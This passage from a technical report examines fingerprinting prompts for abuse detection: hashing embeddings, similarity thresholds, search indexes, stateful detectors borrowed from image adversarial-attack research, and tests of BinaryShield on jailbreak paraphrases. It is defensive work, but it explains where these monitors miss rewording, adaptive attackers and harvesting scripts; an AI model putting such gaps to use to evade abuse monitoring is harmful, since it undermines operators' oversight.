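BinaryShield, Microsoft's system for sharing attack fingerprints, uses the signs of the embedding's numbers instead of random vectors. Gill and colleagues write a 1 for each positive number and a 0 for the rest, which is equivalent to using 768 hyperplanes fixed by the coordinate axes. This takes less computation, but step 2 of the proof no longer holds, so the θ/π guarantee is lost.

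Using the signs of a vector's coordinates as hash bits can give a poor estimate of cosine similarity. For example, the vectors (0.9, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1) and (0.9, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) have a cosine of 0.93, so random hyperplanes would give them different bits about 12% of the time, but their signs differ in three of the four coordinates. The large first coordinate determines nearly all of the cosine but gets only one bit.

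Real embeddings depart from the law in two main ways. First, some coordinates are not centred on zero. If a coordinate averages 0.05 across all prompts with a standard deviation of 0.02, and its values follow a bell curve, more than 99% of prompts get a 1 there, so the bit carries almost no information. Second, coordinates are correlated. If the 768 coordinates formed 192 groups of four, and the four signs in each group always matched, unrelated prompts would still differ in 384 bits on average, but the standard deviation would double to 28.

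Gill and colleagues report a mean distance of 384.44 bits, with a standard deviation of 13.65, between pairs of randomly generated bit strings. These figures are almost exactly what the law predicts for a cosine of 0, but because the strings were not made from prompts, they do not show how far apart two unrelated prompts are.

Xiao (2026) proves in *Covariance Structure and Coordinate Heterogeneity Govern Binary Quantization of Contrastive Embeddings* that applying the same random rotation to every embedding before taking signs restores the law. But this doesn't always improve the search. In *When Does Low-Bit Quantization Preserve the Decisions of Vector Search?*, Xiao and Cao (2026) measured how often the codes failed to rank a query's nearest neighbour ahead of another of its 32 nearest. On text embeddings from the company Cohere, plain signs failed in 8.89% of comparisons and rotated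 signs in 15.58%. On GIST, a set of image descriptors whose coordinates all have the same sign, every plain code was identical, so plain signs failed in every comparison. Rotated signs failed in 14.80%.

Most of the errors occur when the two distances being compared are nearly equal. With two bits per coordinate on the Cohere data, the codes changed the result of 48.6% of the comparisons in which the true distances differed by less than a quarter of the typical error, but none of the 309 in which they differed by more than five times the typical error. An operator can therefore expect a sign code to misorder similar prompts but rarely to rank an unrelated prompt above a near-copy.

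In the same experiment, rotation raised the rank correlation between coded and true distances from 0.747 to 0.907 for the two-bit codes (1 would be perfect agreement between the two orderings), but it also raised the rate of failure to find the nearest neighbour from 5.83% to 8.81%. Rotation may therefore help an operator who applies one cut-off to all prompts, because a distance of 200 bits must then indicate roughly the same degree of similarity for every prompt, while an operator who wants the ten closest prompts may do better without it. This is an inference, because the experiment tested rankings and not cut-offs. Xiao is also an author of QuIVer, a search system that depends on unrotated codes, so independent tests on prompts would be valuable.

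*A Survey on Deep Text Hashing* (2025) mentions choosing the bits by cutting each coordinate at its median instead of at zero, so that each bit is 1 for about half of the texts. *Evolutionary Feature-wise Thresholding for Binary Representation of NLP Embeddings* (2025) proposes a separate threshold for each coordinate. The survey also covers networks that learn to produce codes directly. During training, a penalty of ‖*z* − sign(*z*)‖² pushes each coordinate of the output *z* towards ±1, so that rounding it to a bit loses little information. A learned code may preserve meaning better, but it needs training data that resembles the operator's traffic.

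### Why unrelated prompts can look similar

Unrelated prompts have a cosine near 0 with some models, but many models place all their embeddings in a narrow region of the space, which raises the cosine. Researchers call this uneven spread anisotropy. *Correlation Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.4 to 0.7 between unrelated sentences for models in the BERT family. In an extreme case, Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, found an average of 0.996 for GPT-2, an early language model with 41% of its variance in a single coordinate.

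A simple model explains the effect. Each embedding has length 1 and is the sum of a part shared by all texts, with squared length 0.7, and an individual part perpendicular to it. Two unrelated texts have perpendicular individual parts, so their cosine similarity is 0.7. Two paraphrases whose individual parts have a cosine similarity of 0.8 have an overall similarity of 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.94. With 768 random hyperplanes, the expected distances are 194 bits for the unrelated pair and 85 for the paraphrases. Subtracting the shared part first increases these distances to 384 and 157 bits, which roughly doubles the gap between them.

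The operator can estimate the shared part by averaging the embeddings of a sample of past prompts. Subtracting this average centres the data, a step that *Bilinear Random Projections for Locality-Sensitive Binary Codes* (2015) assumes has already been done. The θ/π law holds without centring, but the bits are then less evenly split. Rotation is not a substitute for centring. Xiao describes it as a way to make signs more varied, which can be measured with a score from 0 (all signs equal) to 1 (an even split). Rotation raised the score from 0 to 0.511 on GIST, but lowered it from 0.747 to 0.563 on the Cohere embeddings, probably because it spread the offset of a few coordinates across all of them.

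An operator can't carry a similarity threshold over from one embedding model to another. *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?* (2026) tested two models for semantic caching, in which a service stores past answers and reuses one when a similar query arrives. Random pairs of queries had an average cosine similarity of about 0 with MiniLM, a small model, and 0.69–0.76 with gte-base. A threshold of 0.55 was usable with MiniLM but would have matched almost every query with every other under gte-base, so the experimenters raised it to 0.85. In another part of their system, a threshold of 0.90 matched 47–89% of the gte-base neighbours that only shared a topic, and they raised it to 0.95.

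A model with a higher baseline may still rank matches well, in which case the operator only needs to adjust the threshold. Parupudi found that the share of the variance in the largest coordinate predicted problems better than the average cosine of random pairs did.

A larger log also needs a stricter threshold. If one unrelated pair in a million falls within the threshold, searching a log of 100 million prompts returns about 100 false matches for each new prompt. *An Ensemble Embedding Approach for Improving Semantic Caching Performance in LLM-based Systems* (2025) chose a cosine threshold of 0.80 because it best balanced precision and recall on labelled pairs of questions. A threshold chosen this way would probably be too loose for a query log, where the ratio of unrelated pairs to true matches is much higher than in a typical labelled set.

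Measuring the distances between random pairs of prompts in the operator's own log would be better. A sample of 100,000 prompts contains about 5 billion pairs, enough to show how often very small distances occur. Some of those pairs will be real repeats, so someone has to read the closest ones before counting them as chance matches.

For some prompts, no threshold works. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) points out that adding a constraint to a question can change the right answer while barely changing the embedding. If a question that needs a different answer is closer to the stored question than a true paraphrase is, any threshold that accepts the paraphrase also accepts the question with the different answer. Prompt E, the reversed question, may well be closer to A than C is.

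### Choosing an embedding model

Taking embeddings from the AI system itself requires the least extra computation, because it already computes long lists of numbers for every prompt as it prepares a reply. Parupudi's results suggest that these should not be used directly. He compared 19 models on seven datasets of sentence pairs, most of them in English, and measured how well cosine similarity matched the labels. The average rank correlation was 0.602 for the ten models with well-spread embeddings and 0.324 for the other nine, most of which were plain language models. Removing the ten directions with the most variance raised the lower average to 0.417, but slightly reduced performance for the well-spread models, where those directions carried useful information.

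Most of the well-spread models had gone through contrastive training, which rewards a model for placing matching texts close together and other texts further apart. But E5-Mistral was unevenly spread despite this training, and multilingual BERT was well spread without it. An operator can check a model by embedding a sample of prompts and finding the largest share of the variance that any one coordinate holds. Parupudi treated anything above 1% as uneven.

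Gill and colleagues tested BinaryShield with ModernBERT, an open model, and with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, which runs on a provider's servers. An operator can run an open model inside its own privacy boundary and keep the same version indefinitely. To use a hosted model, the operator has to send the text of every prompt to the provider, which can also withdraw the model.

### Choosing the number of bits

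With random hyperplanes, the operator can choose any number of bits. More bits reduce the random error of the hash, which matters most when two similarities are close, but they don't correct errors in the embedding. A 64-bit code puts pairs with cosines of 0.9 and 0.85 at expected distances of 9 and 11 bits, with a standard deviation of about 3, so the two are hard to distinguish. The distances are 110 and 136 with 768 bits, with a standard deviation of about 10, and 441 and 543 with 3,072 bits, with a standard deviation of about 20.

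Taking the sign of each coordinate directly gives one bit per coordinate, so the code can only be shortened by shortening the embedding. Some models concentrate the most useful information in the first coordinates so that users can drop the rest. *Balancing hierarchical representation and quantization* (2026) gives an example of a million 1,024-number embeddings, which take 4.10 GB. Keeping the first 128 numbers at 8 bits each reduces this to 0.13 GB and preserves the order of two candidate texts. Keeping only the signs of those 128 numbers takes 0.02 GB, but the query and the relevant text then have identical codes, and the search can no longer rank close neighbours. This is a serious problem for a search engine, but it may not matter to an operator who only needs to know that a close match exists, as long as unrelated prompts don't also get the same code.

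A second bit per coordinate can record whether the coordinate's magnitude is above the average for that embedding. When Xiao tried this on six collections of vectors, four of them text or code, the share of the true ten nearest neighbours found by a search rose by 11 to 21 percentage points. For OpenAI's embeddings, the reported share was 84.1% with 3,072 dimensions and 81.2% with 1,536, so doubling the storage added about three points.

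The operator could also use the codes to find candidates, then rank those more carefully. According to *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026), a system called Binary Passage Retriever finds candidates with binary codes and reranks them with continuous (unrounded) vectors. The operator can rerank without storing anything more by comparing the new prompt's full embedding with the stored codes. Keeping the full embeddings of old prompts on cheap disk would allow a more exact ranking, but they take 32 times the space of one-bit codes and reveal more about users.

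### Long prompts, other languages and new models

Every embedding model has a maximum input length, and software often drops the excess without warning. A common version of MiniLM processes only the first 256 word pieces by default. If an application puts a 300-token system prompt before each message, the message is cut off and every request gets the same fingerprint. Embedding the latest message separately avoids this. Splitting a long message into overlapping sections works for embeddings as it does for shingles, but each section adds another fingerprint to the log.

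Gill and colleagues tested only English prompts, and Parupudi did not test matching across languages. A multilingual embedding model should place a prompt near its translation, but the distance may depend on the pair of languages, so the same threshold could be strict for French and loose for Thai. An operator could measure this by translating a few thousand logged prompts and comparing each prompt's fingerprint with its translation's. The operator could also translate every prompt into English before fingerprinting, but this adds a model call for each non-English prompt and may remove distinctive phrasing.

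If the operator changes the embedding model, new fingerprints can't be compared with those in the old log. The coordinates of two models have no fixed relation, so even the same prompt may get codes that differ in about half their bits. To re-encode the log, the operator needs the original text, which it may have deleted for privacy reasons. At 1,000 prompts a second, re-encoding 300 million prompts would take about three and a half days. The operator can instead run both models until the old fingerprints expire, which doubles the embedding work for that period. Services that exchange fingerprints have to switch models together and use the same random vectors.

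### Storage and full scans

The storage needed for a log's fingerprints, in bytes, is the number of prompts times the number of bits per fingerprint, divided by eight. At 768 bits each, the fingerprints of a hundred million prompts take 9.6 GB, not counting times and account numbers.

Gill and colleagues consider an organisation that receives 100 million prompts a day across ten services and keeps them for 30 days, or 300 million prompts per service. Their largest tests used 3,072-bit fingerprints, which take 384 bytes each and 115 GB per service. The paper gives 111 GB, and the difference seems to come from mixing two definitions of a megabyte. It puts the full embeddings at 7.1 TB, assuming 64 bits per number. At the more usual 32 bits, they take about 3.7 TB, so the fingerprints are 32 times smaller, not 64. A 768-bit code for the same prompts would take 29 GB.

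The simplest search compares a new fingerprint with every one in the log, so it finds all those within the chosen distance. Gill and colleagues searched for 968 attack prompts among 100,000 entries. This took 14.52 seconds with full embeddings (about 15 milliseconds per prompt) and 0.38 seconds with binary fingerprints (about 0.39 milliseconds).

If the time grows in proportion to the size of the log, checking the same 968 attacks against 300 million fingerprints would take about 19 minutes. In the test, the time started at 0.032 seconds for 10,000 entries and grew slightly faster than the log. Nineteen minutes is fast enough for an operator who receives a list of known attacks and wants to search last month's traffic. To compare every new prompt with the whole log, each service would need roughly 140 times the computing power of the test, because each comparison would take about 1.2 seconds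 and each service receives about 116 prompts a second.

### Searching without a full scan

For live traffic, the operator needs an index that skips most of the log. The block method that Manku and colleagues used for web pages would skip too little of it with these codes. To guarantee finding a code 110 bits away, the operator would have to cut the 768 bits into 111 blocks of about seven bits, and around 60% of unrelated codes would match on at least one block by chance.

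Multi-table hashing does not guarantee finding every near-duplicate. The operator cuts the 768-bit code into 48 groups of 16 bits and keeps a lookup table for each, much like banding with MinHash. Two prompts become candidates if they agree on all 16 bits of any group. With random hyperplanes, the probability of this is 1 − (1 − (1 − θ/π)^16)^48, where θ is the angle between the prompts' embeddings. The probability is 98.5% at a cosine similarity of 0.9 and 71% at 0.8, so the tables would miss nearly three in ten paraphrases at 0.8.

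Uneven embeddings can make this method much slower. If unrelated prompts have a cosine of 0, a search of 100 million prompts returns about 73,000 chance candidates, which a computer can check quickly. If they have a cosine of 0.7, the search returns about 36 million, and the tables save very little work. Centring the embeddings therefore matters for speed as well as accuracy. Longer groups would also reduce chance candidates, but the operator would need more tables to find the same matches.

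A graph index links each stored code to a few dozen others near it. The search starts at an entry point, moves repeatedly to linked codes that are closer to the new prompt, and stops when it finds nothing closer. The Vamana method builds such a graph but leaves out a link if an already linked neighbour is close enough to the link's target, so that the links lead in different directions.

How well a graph works depends heavily on the data. Xiao and Cao report that QuIVer, which builds its graph from two-bit codes, finds 99.19% of the ten nearest neighbours on Cohere text embeddings but only 3.28% on GIST image descriptors with the same search settings. Before relying on a graph, operators should compare its results with a full scan on a sample of their own traffic.

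The table compares the options for 100 million prompts with 768-bit codes, assuming four bytes for each table entry or link.

| Method | Codes compared per new prompt | Memory beyond the codes | Matches missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full scan | 100 million | None | None within the chosen distance |
| 48 tables of 16 bits | 73,000 if unrelated prompts have cosine 0; 36 million if 0.7 | 19 GB | 1.5% at cosine 0.9; 29% at 0.8 |
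| Graph with 32 links per prompt | Usually a small fraction of the log | 13 GB | For QuIVer, 0.8% of the ten nearest on Cohere text; 97% on GIST |

Graphs also make it harder to count repeats, because a graph search normally returns a fixed number of nearest neighbours. If that number is ten, the operator sees ten matches whether a harvesting script has sent ten similar prompts or a million. The operator could get around this by storing one fingerprint for each group of near-identical prompts, along with a running count. Old entries are also hard to delete from a graph, because other codes may depend on their links to stay connected to the rest. With lookup tables, the operator can start a new set each day and delete the oldest.

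## From matching prompts to an alarm

A search of the query log returns a list of earlier prompts that resemble the new one. Most of these lists are harmless, because ordinary users repeat themselves and one another, so the operator needs a rule for choosing which to act on. The best-documented rules come from work on image classifiers and apply only partly to prompts.

### The alarm rule

A basic rule triggers an action when a new prompt is within distance *r* of at least *m* prompts from the past *w* days. The operator has to choose *r*, *m*, *w* and the action, and whether to search only the same account's prompts or everybody's.

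These choices depend on one another. At its peak, the largest harvesting campaign that Anthropic has measured sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, all with the same added prompt. A rule that requires 10,000 matches across all accounts would fire within about five minutes. If the operator counted each account separately, an average account would take at least 11 days to reach 10,000, so the alarm would never go off if the log went back only a week. The operator could lower *m* to 1,000, but many legitimate scripts send 1,000 similar prompts in a week.

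When the operator is looking for known attacks, *m* can be 1.

### Why a larger log produces more false matches

Suppose that two unrelated prompts match with probability *f*. A new prompt fails to match one particular logged prompt with probability 1 − *f*, and fails to match any of *N* logged prompts with probability (1 − *f*)^*N*, if the comparisons are independent. The probability of at least one false match is therefore

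1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*.

Even with an *f* of one in a hundred million (10⁻⁸), the probability of at least one false match is 63% when the log holds a hundred million prompts. The table uses the same *f* and also gives the probability of five or more false matches.

| Prompts in the log | At least one false match | At least five |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (one busy account) | 0.001% | Practically zero |
| 1 million | 1% | Practically zero |
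| 10 million | 9.5% | Below 0.0001% |
| 100 million | 63% | 0.4% |
| 300 million | 95% | 18% |
| 1 billion | Over 99.99% | 97% |

The threshold can therefore be much looser for a single account's log than for a log of all accounts. Requiring several matches also helps, but less than one would expect from the last column, because benign prompts are not independent. A prompt that matches one copy of a popular homework question will match all the others too.

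To keep the probability of a false match at 1% with 100 million logged prompts, the operator needs an *f* of about 10⁻¹⁰. Checking that *f* is this low takes a large sample. At that rate, the 5 billion pairs in a sample of 100,000 prompts would contain half a false match on average, and the roughly 500 billion pairs in a sample of a million would contain about 50.

A short list of known attacks produces fewer false matches. With 968 attacks on the list and an *f* of 10⁻⁸, a benign prompt has about a 0.001% chance of a false match. An operator who receives 100 million prompts a day would still get nearly 1,000 false matches.

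### One account's history

An adversarial example is an image changed so slightly that a person hardly notices, but enough to make a classifier give the wrong label. An attacker who can't see inside the classifier can look for one by sending many slightly different versions of an image and using each answer to choose the next. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed detecting this search, because recognising a single adversarial image had proved very difficult.

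Their detector keeps a separate history for each account, limited by time or by number of queries. A neural network turns each image into 256 numbers. The network learned in training to place an image close to its rotated, cropped or brightened copies, and to keep different images at least a certain distance apart. For each new query, the detector finds the 50 most similar earlier queries from the same account and averages their distances. If the average is below a threshold, the operator bans the account, either immediately or after a random number of further queries. The delay makes it harder for the attacker to work out which query caused the ban.

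Chen and colleagues tested the detector on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images. They set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the training images if they arrived as queries in random order. Comparing each query with more neighbours allows a looser threshold at the same false-positive rate, but the benefit levels off at about 50 neighbours, and the detector can't flag anything until it has that many earlier queries.

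One attack needed an average of 325,200 queries to produce an adversarial example and set off 6,377 alarms. The other needed 14,720 queries and set off 288. Both attacks averaged one alarm for every 51 queries, which is about as early as a rule with 50 neighbours can fire. Both still succeeded every time, because the experiment let the attacker continue after each alarm. The protection comes from making the attacker open a new account after each alarm, which means 288 or 6,377 accounts for one image. That might deter a lone attacker who needs a new payment card for each account, but the harvesting campaign already had more than 3,500 accounts.

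### One log for all accounts

Blacklight compares each query with those from every account, so opening new accounts doesn't give the attacker a fresh start. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, compute and compare the fingerprints as follows:

1. Round each pixel value, which runs from 0 to 255, into bins 50 wide. This removes most tiny changes.
2. Write the pixel values out as one long row, and take every run of 20 consecutive values (50 for large images). A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and so gives 3,053 overlapping segments.
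3. Hash each segment with a cryptographic hash and a secret random value, called a salt.
4. Sort the hashes by size and keep the top 50 as the fingerprint.
5. Flag the new image if it shares more than 25 of its 50 hashes with any one stored fingerprint.

The segments resemble shingles, and keeping the hashes at one end of the numerical order is closely related to MinHash. A change that moves one pixel value into a different bin alters at most 20 of the 3,053 hashes, so on average it affects only a third of a hash in the fingerprint. The salt prevents an attacker from predicting which hashes the detector will keep. The operator can empty the log and change the salt every day or two.

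The paper also bounds the probability of a match. Let two images have *n* hashes each and differ in *D* of them. The probability that they share more than 25 of the 50 hashes they keep is at most the probability that 50 hashes drawn at random from the *n* include more than 25 of the *n* − *D* shared ones. This bound is less than one in a million when the images share 20% of their hashes and close to 1 when they share 80%. Measurements on CIFAR-10 followed it closely. The rule therefore separates similar from dissimilar images sharply, as banding does for text.

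Li and colleagues ran five attacks on classifiers for four image collections. Blacklight detected every attack before it finished. It detected four of them after an average of 2 to 7 queries and flagged at least 95% of each attack's queries. The fifth, which starts from a different image and closes in slowly, took 19 to 48 queries to detect, and Blacklight flagged 62–95% of its queries. When Blacklight rejected every flagged query, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries.

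They also ran Chen and colleagues' detector on CIFAR-10. It flagged fewer than 2% of the attack queries, as expected, because it clears its history after each alarm and then needs 50 more queries before it can raise another. Attackers who kept going after each alarm succeeded in 78–100% of cases.

At a threshold of 25 shared hashes, Blacklight flagged fewer than 0.1% of benign images. On CIFAR-10, the rate was 0.0% at this threshold and 0.74% at a threshold of 15. These rates are per query, and the test collections held 10,000 to 50,000 images. If 0.1% of images had a false match in a log of 10,000, *f* would be about 10⁻⁷, and 63% of images would have a false match in a log of 10 million. The true *f* could be far lower, but the experiment was too small to show it.

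### Returning the earlier answer

Blacklight compares pixels, so shifting or rotating an image can change its fingerprint greatly. *AdvQDet* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) goes back to comparing embeddings but keeps a single log for all accounts. It fine-tunes the image encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, so that altered copies of an image get similar embeddings. A query raises an alarm if its cosine similarity with any stored query exceeds 0.95 for small images or 0.90 for large ones.

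Across seven attacks and five image collections, AdvQDet detected an average of 97% of attacks within three queries and 99% within five, compared with 49% and 50% for Blacklight. Most of Blacklight's failures came from three attacks, which it almost never caught within five queries but usually caught within about ten. Wang and colleagues argue that AdvQDet's false positives should be rare because natural images are well spread out, but they give no measured rate, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from better embeddings and how much from a looser threshold.

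When the detector finds a match, it can return the answer it gave to the earlier query. The attacker learns nothing new, and a benign user who sent a similar photograph probably still gets the right label. A false positive therefore does much less harm than it would if a match led to a ban.

Returning a stored reply to a matching prompt would be a poor response for a language model, because a user who sent prompt E, the reversed question, might get the answer to prompt A. The stored reply could also contain another customer's private information. An operator could return stored replies only for exact repeats from the same account, but this would do little against the variations that the fingerprints are meant to find.

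The embeddings are also large, at 2,048 bytes each. Storing them for a million users who send 100 queries each would take 191 GB, by the paper's estimate. Comparing one query with a million embeddings took 8.29 milliseconds on a graphics processor. At that speed, comparing a query with all 100 million would take about 0.8 seconds.

### The trade-off between detection and false positives

A looser threshold catches more altered copies and also matches more unrelated queries. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derived an upper limit on the detection rate for a given false-positive rate. Their detector turns each image into a set of features and reports a match if two sets are within distance τ. They assume that the distance between two images' features is always between *K*₁ and *K*₂ times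 the distance between the images themselves. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that an attacker changes an image by an amount of size *s*. The features move by at least *K*₁*s*, so the detector can match the two versions only if *s* ≤ τ/*K*₁.
2. Any two natural images closer together than τ/*K*₂ will match. Let *M* be the average distance between natural images. By Markov's inequality, the share of pairs further apart than τ/*K*₂ is at most *MK*₂/τ.
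3. If α is the false-positive rate, the share of natural pairs that don't match is 1 − α, so 1 − α ≤ *MK*₂/τ. Therefore τ ≤ *MK*₂/(1 − α).
4. Putting this into step 1, the detection rate is at most the probability that *s* ≤ (*K*₂/*K*₁) × *M*/(1 − α).

The theorem gives this probability exactly for changes drawn from a bell curve.

The limit is very loose for the attacks it was meant to describe. *K*₂ is at least as large as *K*₁, so the limit matters only when the attacker's changes are at least as large as the average distance between two natural images, and image attacks make far smaller changes. The false-positive rate α has little effect in the range an operator would accept, since raising it from 0 to 1% changes the last term by only 1%.

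Here α is the probability that a single pair of natural images matches, so it corresponds to *f*. The formula doesn't include the size of the log. A rate of 1% would be unusable, because a log of just 100 queries would produce a false match 63% of the time.

In their experiments, Hooda and colleagues varied the thresholds of Blacklight and of PIHA, a detector that uses another kind of image hash, and estimated most false-positive rates from a million images. In every setting, catching more of the altered images meant flagging more natural ones, and this trade-off worsened as the alterations grew. Larger alterations also gave the attacker less accurate information about the classifier, which partly offset the lower detection rate.

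### Using the model's answers as well

Similarity alone can't distinguish an attack from the images of a security camera that sends nearly the same picture all day. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) adds a second test based on the order of the classifier's outputs.

The first stage groups similar queries using a method like Blacklight's, but with coarser rounding and more randomness. Once a group has 15 queries, the second stage takes the label the classifier gave the first query and lists the probability the classifier assigned to that label for each query, in order. It then applies the Ljung–Box test, which checks whether values in a series are correlated with the values a few places before them. An attacker chooses each image based on earlier answers, so the probability tends to drift. When the images come from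 a camera, the probabilities should vary without a pattern. The detector raises an alarm if the test's *p*-value is below 0.025.

They compared the detector with Blacklight on sequences of 50 queries, with 100 sequences of each type. The table shows how many sequences each detector flagged.

| Type of sequence | Blacklight, small images | Blacklight, large images | Two-stage detector, both sizes |
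|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Random images | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| One image with random noise added | 97 | 76 | 0 |
| Camera stills | 100 | 96 | 0 |

After Blacklight was tuned to avoid false positives, it stopped flagging benign sequences but caught only 53 of the attacks on small images and 41 on large ones. The two-stage detector did much better. It had no false positives in 300 benign sequences, though its true false-positive rate could still be about 1%. Probabilities might also drift for a camera watching a street at dusk.

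In another experiment, they hid attack queries among thousands of benign images, and the detector needed an average of 20 queries to find an attack on small images and 45 on large ones. The paper's headline false-positive rate of 0.06 comes from this experiment and means 6% of the flagged queries were benign. It isn't comparable with the 0.1% for Blacklight, which is the share of benign queries that Blacklight flagged.

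The main rules compare as follows.

| Detector | Log | What triggers an alarm | Proposed response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | One per account | Small average distance to the 50 nearest queries | Ban the account |
| Blacklight (Li and colleagues) | All accounts, emptied every day or two | More than 25 of 50 hashes shared with one query | Reject the query |
| AdvQDet (Wang and colleagues) | All accounts | Cosine above 0.90 or 0.95 with one query | Return the earlier answer |
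| Two-stage (Lee, Fang and Chang) | One mixed stream of queries | 15 similar queries whose answers are correlated in order | Flag the group as an attack |

Attackers who adapt to a detector have evaded several of these image-based systems, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

### How much carries over to language models

The image detectors work because the attacker has to send similar queries. An adversarial example must stay close to the original picture, and the search for it usually takes hundreds or thousands of small steps. Li and colleagues found that consecutive attack images were 20 to 380 times closer together than random pairs of benign ones. But a person who wants a language model to answer a forbidden question can reword it as thoroughly as prompt C rewords prompt A, or try a different technique. Comparing embeddings should help detect rewording, but probably helps less with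 a change of technique.

Harvesting scripts are a closer parallel to image attacks, because templates are easy to use and produce a lot of similar text. But unlike an image attacker, the developer has a reason to vary the prompts as much as possible, because they want varied answers to train on.

Text is also discrete. Rounding pixel values removes changes that nobody can see, and the nearest equivalent for a prompt is standardizing its spacing, capitals and look-alike characters. After that, the smallest remaining change is usually a different letter or word, which can reverse the meaning of a request, so a detector for prompts can't assume that small changes are insignificant.

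Blacklight's rule would also fail on short prompts. Prompt A has only 18 three-word shingles, so it could never share more than 25 hashes with another prompt, even an exact copy. The operator would have to set the threshold as a proportion of shared hashes instead of a fixed number.

The most serious difference is how often benign queries repeat. Blacklight flagged fewer than 0.1% of benign test images, whereas a locality-sensitive search marked 31% of the WildChat prompts as duplicates. An alarm triggered by a single match would go off too often to be useful on such traffic, so the operator has to require an unusually high number of matches. Linking the accounts that sent the matching prompts is a separate task.

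The best response depends on what the attacker needs. An image attack makes little progress if the system rejects nearly every query after the first few. Someone probing a safeguard needs only one success, which might come before the system has any earlier prompts to match, so rejecting later prompts offers less protection. In harvesting, each answer adds little to the training data, so a late alarm is still valuable. If the operator had stopped the campaign of 151 million exchanges after 10,000 matches, the attacker would have got less than 0.01% of those exchanges.

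Tracking the model's answers could help detect probing. A language model doesn't assign probabilities to a few labels as an image classifier does, so an operator could instead score each reply for how fully it complies with a harmful request and look for a trend within a group of similar prompts. The scores should tend to rise when someone refines an attack step by step, while scores for a company's weekly report prompts should show no trend. The test would probably miss a harvesting script that works through a fixed list, because its next prompt doesn't depend on the last answer. Lee, Fang and Chang tested only image classifiers, so the method would need testing on real prompts.

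Some evidence suggests that these detectors perform poorly outside images. *MalProtect* (2023) describes a stateful detector for systems that recognise malicious software. Attacks evaded earlier stateful detectors more than 60% of the time in most cases, but evaded the malware detector only about 18% of the time at worst. Li and colleagues left language to future work, and Chen and colleagues suggested that each new field would need its own similarity encoder.

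An operator can still set the threshold as Chen and colleagues did, by running benign traffic through the detector and choosing the setting that flags an acceptable share of it. For prompts, the trial should use a log of the same size and age as the real one, with whole days of traffic in their original order, so that homework deadlines and scheduled reports appear as they normally would. The operator would also have to repeat the trial regularly, because benign traffic changes.

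## How well fingerprints catch edited and paraphrased prompts

Gill and colleagues ran the fullest test of fingerprints on real prompts, using BinaryShield, which they built to recognise new versions of known attacks. Studies of semantic caches, which reuse a stored answer when a new question resembles an old one, provide further evidence. A cache returns a wrong answer when two prompts look alike but need different answers, so these studies measure false matches, which the BinaryShield test mostly leaves out.

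### BinaryShield's test on pairs of prompts

Gill and colleagues took real jailbreak prompts, which people write to make a model ignore its safety rules, from a public collection and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to make variants of each one. For the edited variants, they randomly picked 1, 3, 5, 10 or 20 words longer than four letters and had GPT-4o replace them with synonyms. For the paraphrases, GPT-4o rewrote the whole prompt but kept its purpose. Each jailbreak prompt and its variant formed a pair that the detector should match. The researchers also included an equal number of pairs of unrelated benign prompts, which the detector should not match.

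One test compared BinaryShield, which fingerprints a prompt's embedding, with SimHash, which fingerprints its wording. BinaryShield flipped about 12% of its fingerprint bits at random to protect privacy, so its scores reflect any loss from that noise.

The main score is F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). It is 1 for a perfect detector and low if either precision or recall is low. For example, a detector with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1 has an F1 of 0.18.

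BinaryShield and SimHash were both nearly perfect when GPT-4o replaced ten words or fewer. At ten words, BinaryShield made 4 false matches, while SimHash made 8 and missed 40 true pairs. The gap widened with heavier changes.

| Change to the attack | Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 words replaced | BinaryShield | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 20 words replaced | SimHash | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
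| Full paraphrase | BinaryShield | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Full paraphrase | SimHash | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

SimHash's F1 of 0.77 is only 0.10 higher than that of a detector that matches every pair. Half of the pairs are true matches, so such a detector would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67.

Even so, SimHash did better in the test than prompt C would suggest. GPT-4o's paraphrases probably kept more of the original vocabulary than C does, so C would be harder to match than most of them.

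### Finding an attack in a large log

Gill and colleagues also hid the attacks among real conversations from WildChat, then used each attack as a query and checked whether its paraphrase came first or among the first few results. The table gives the results for a log of 100,000 entries. The unhashed embeddings are the full lists of numbers, compared by cosine similarity.

| Method | Right match first | In the top three | In the top five |
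|---|---|---|---|
| BinaryShield | 79.2% | 90.8% | 92.9% |
| Unhashed embeddings | 85.3% | 94.7% | 96.5% |

Shortening the embeddings and adding noise therefore lowered accuracy by about six percentage points for the first result and by less than four for the top five. On WildJailbreak, another collection of attacks, BinaryShield ranked the right match first for 93.8% of queries, compared with 99.3% for the unhashed embeddings.

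The size of the log made little difference to accuracy. BinaryShield's share of correct first results fell from 81.1% with 10,000 entries to 79.2% with 100,000. If each further tenfold increase also lowered the share by about two points, it would be a little over 73% with 100 million entries. But the larger logs added only benign entries. Ordinary conversations seldom resemble jailbreaks, so the entries most likely to outrank the correct match were probably other attacks. A real log would gain more attacks as it grew, so accuracy could fall faster.

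Some of the failures may not matter to an operator. People who share jailbreaks often adapt one another's, so a wrong entry that ranked first may have been another version of the same attack, which an analyst would also want to see.

Every query in this test had a true match in the log, so the results measure how well BinaryShield ranks candidates, not how often it would flag a benign prompt that has no true match.

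### What the BinaryShield test leaves out

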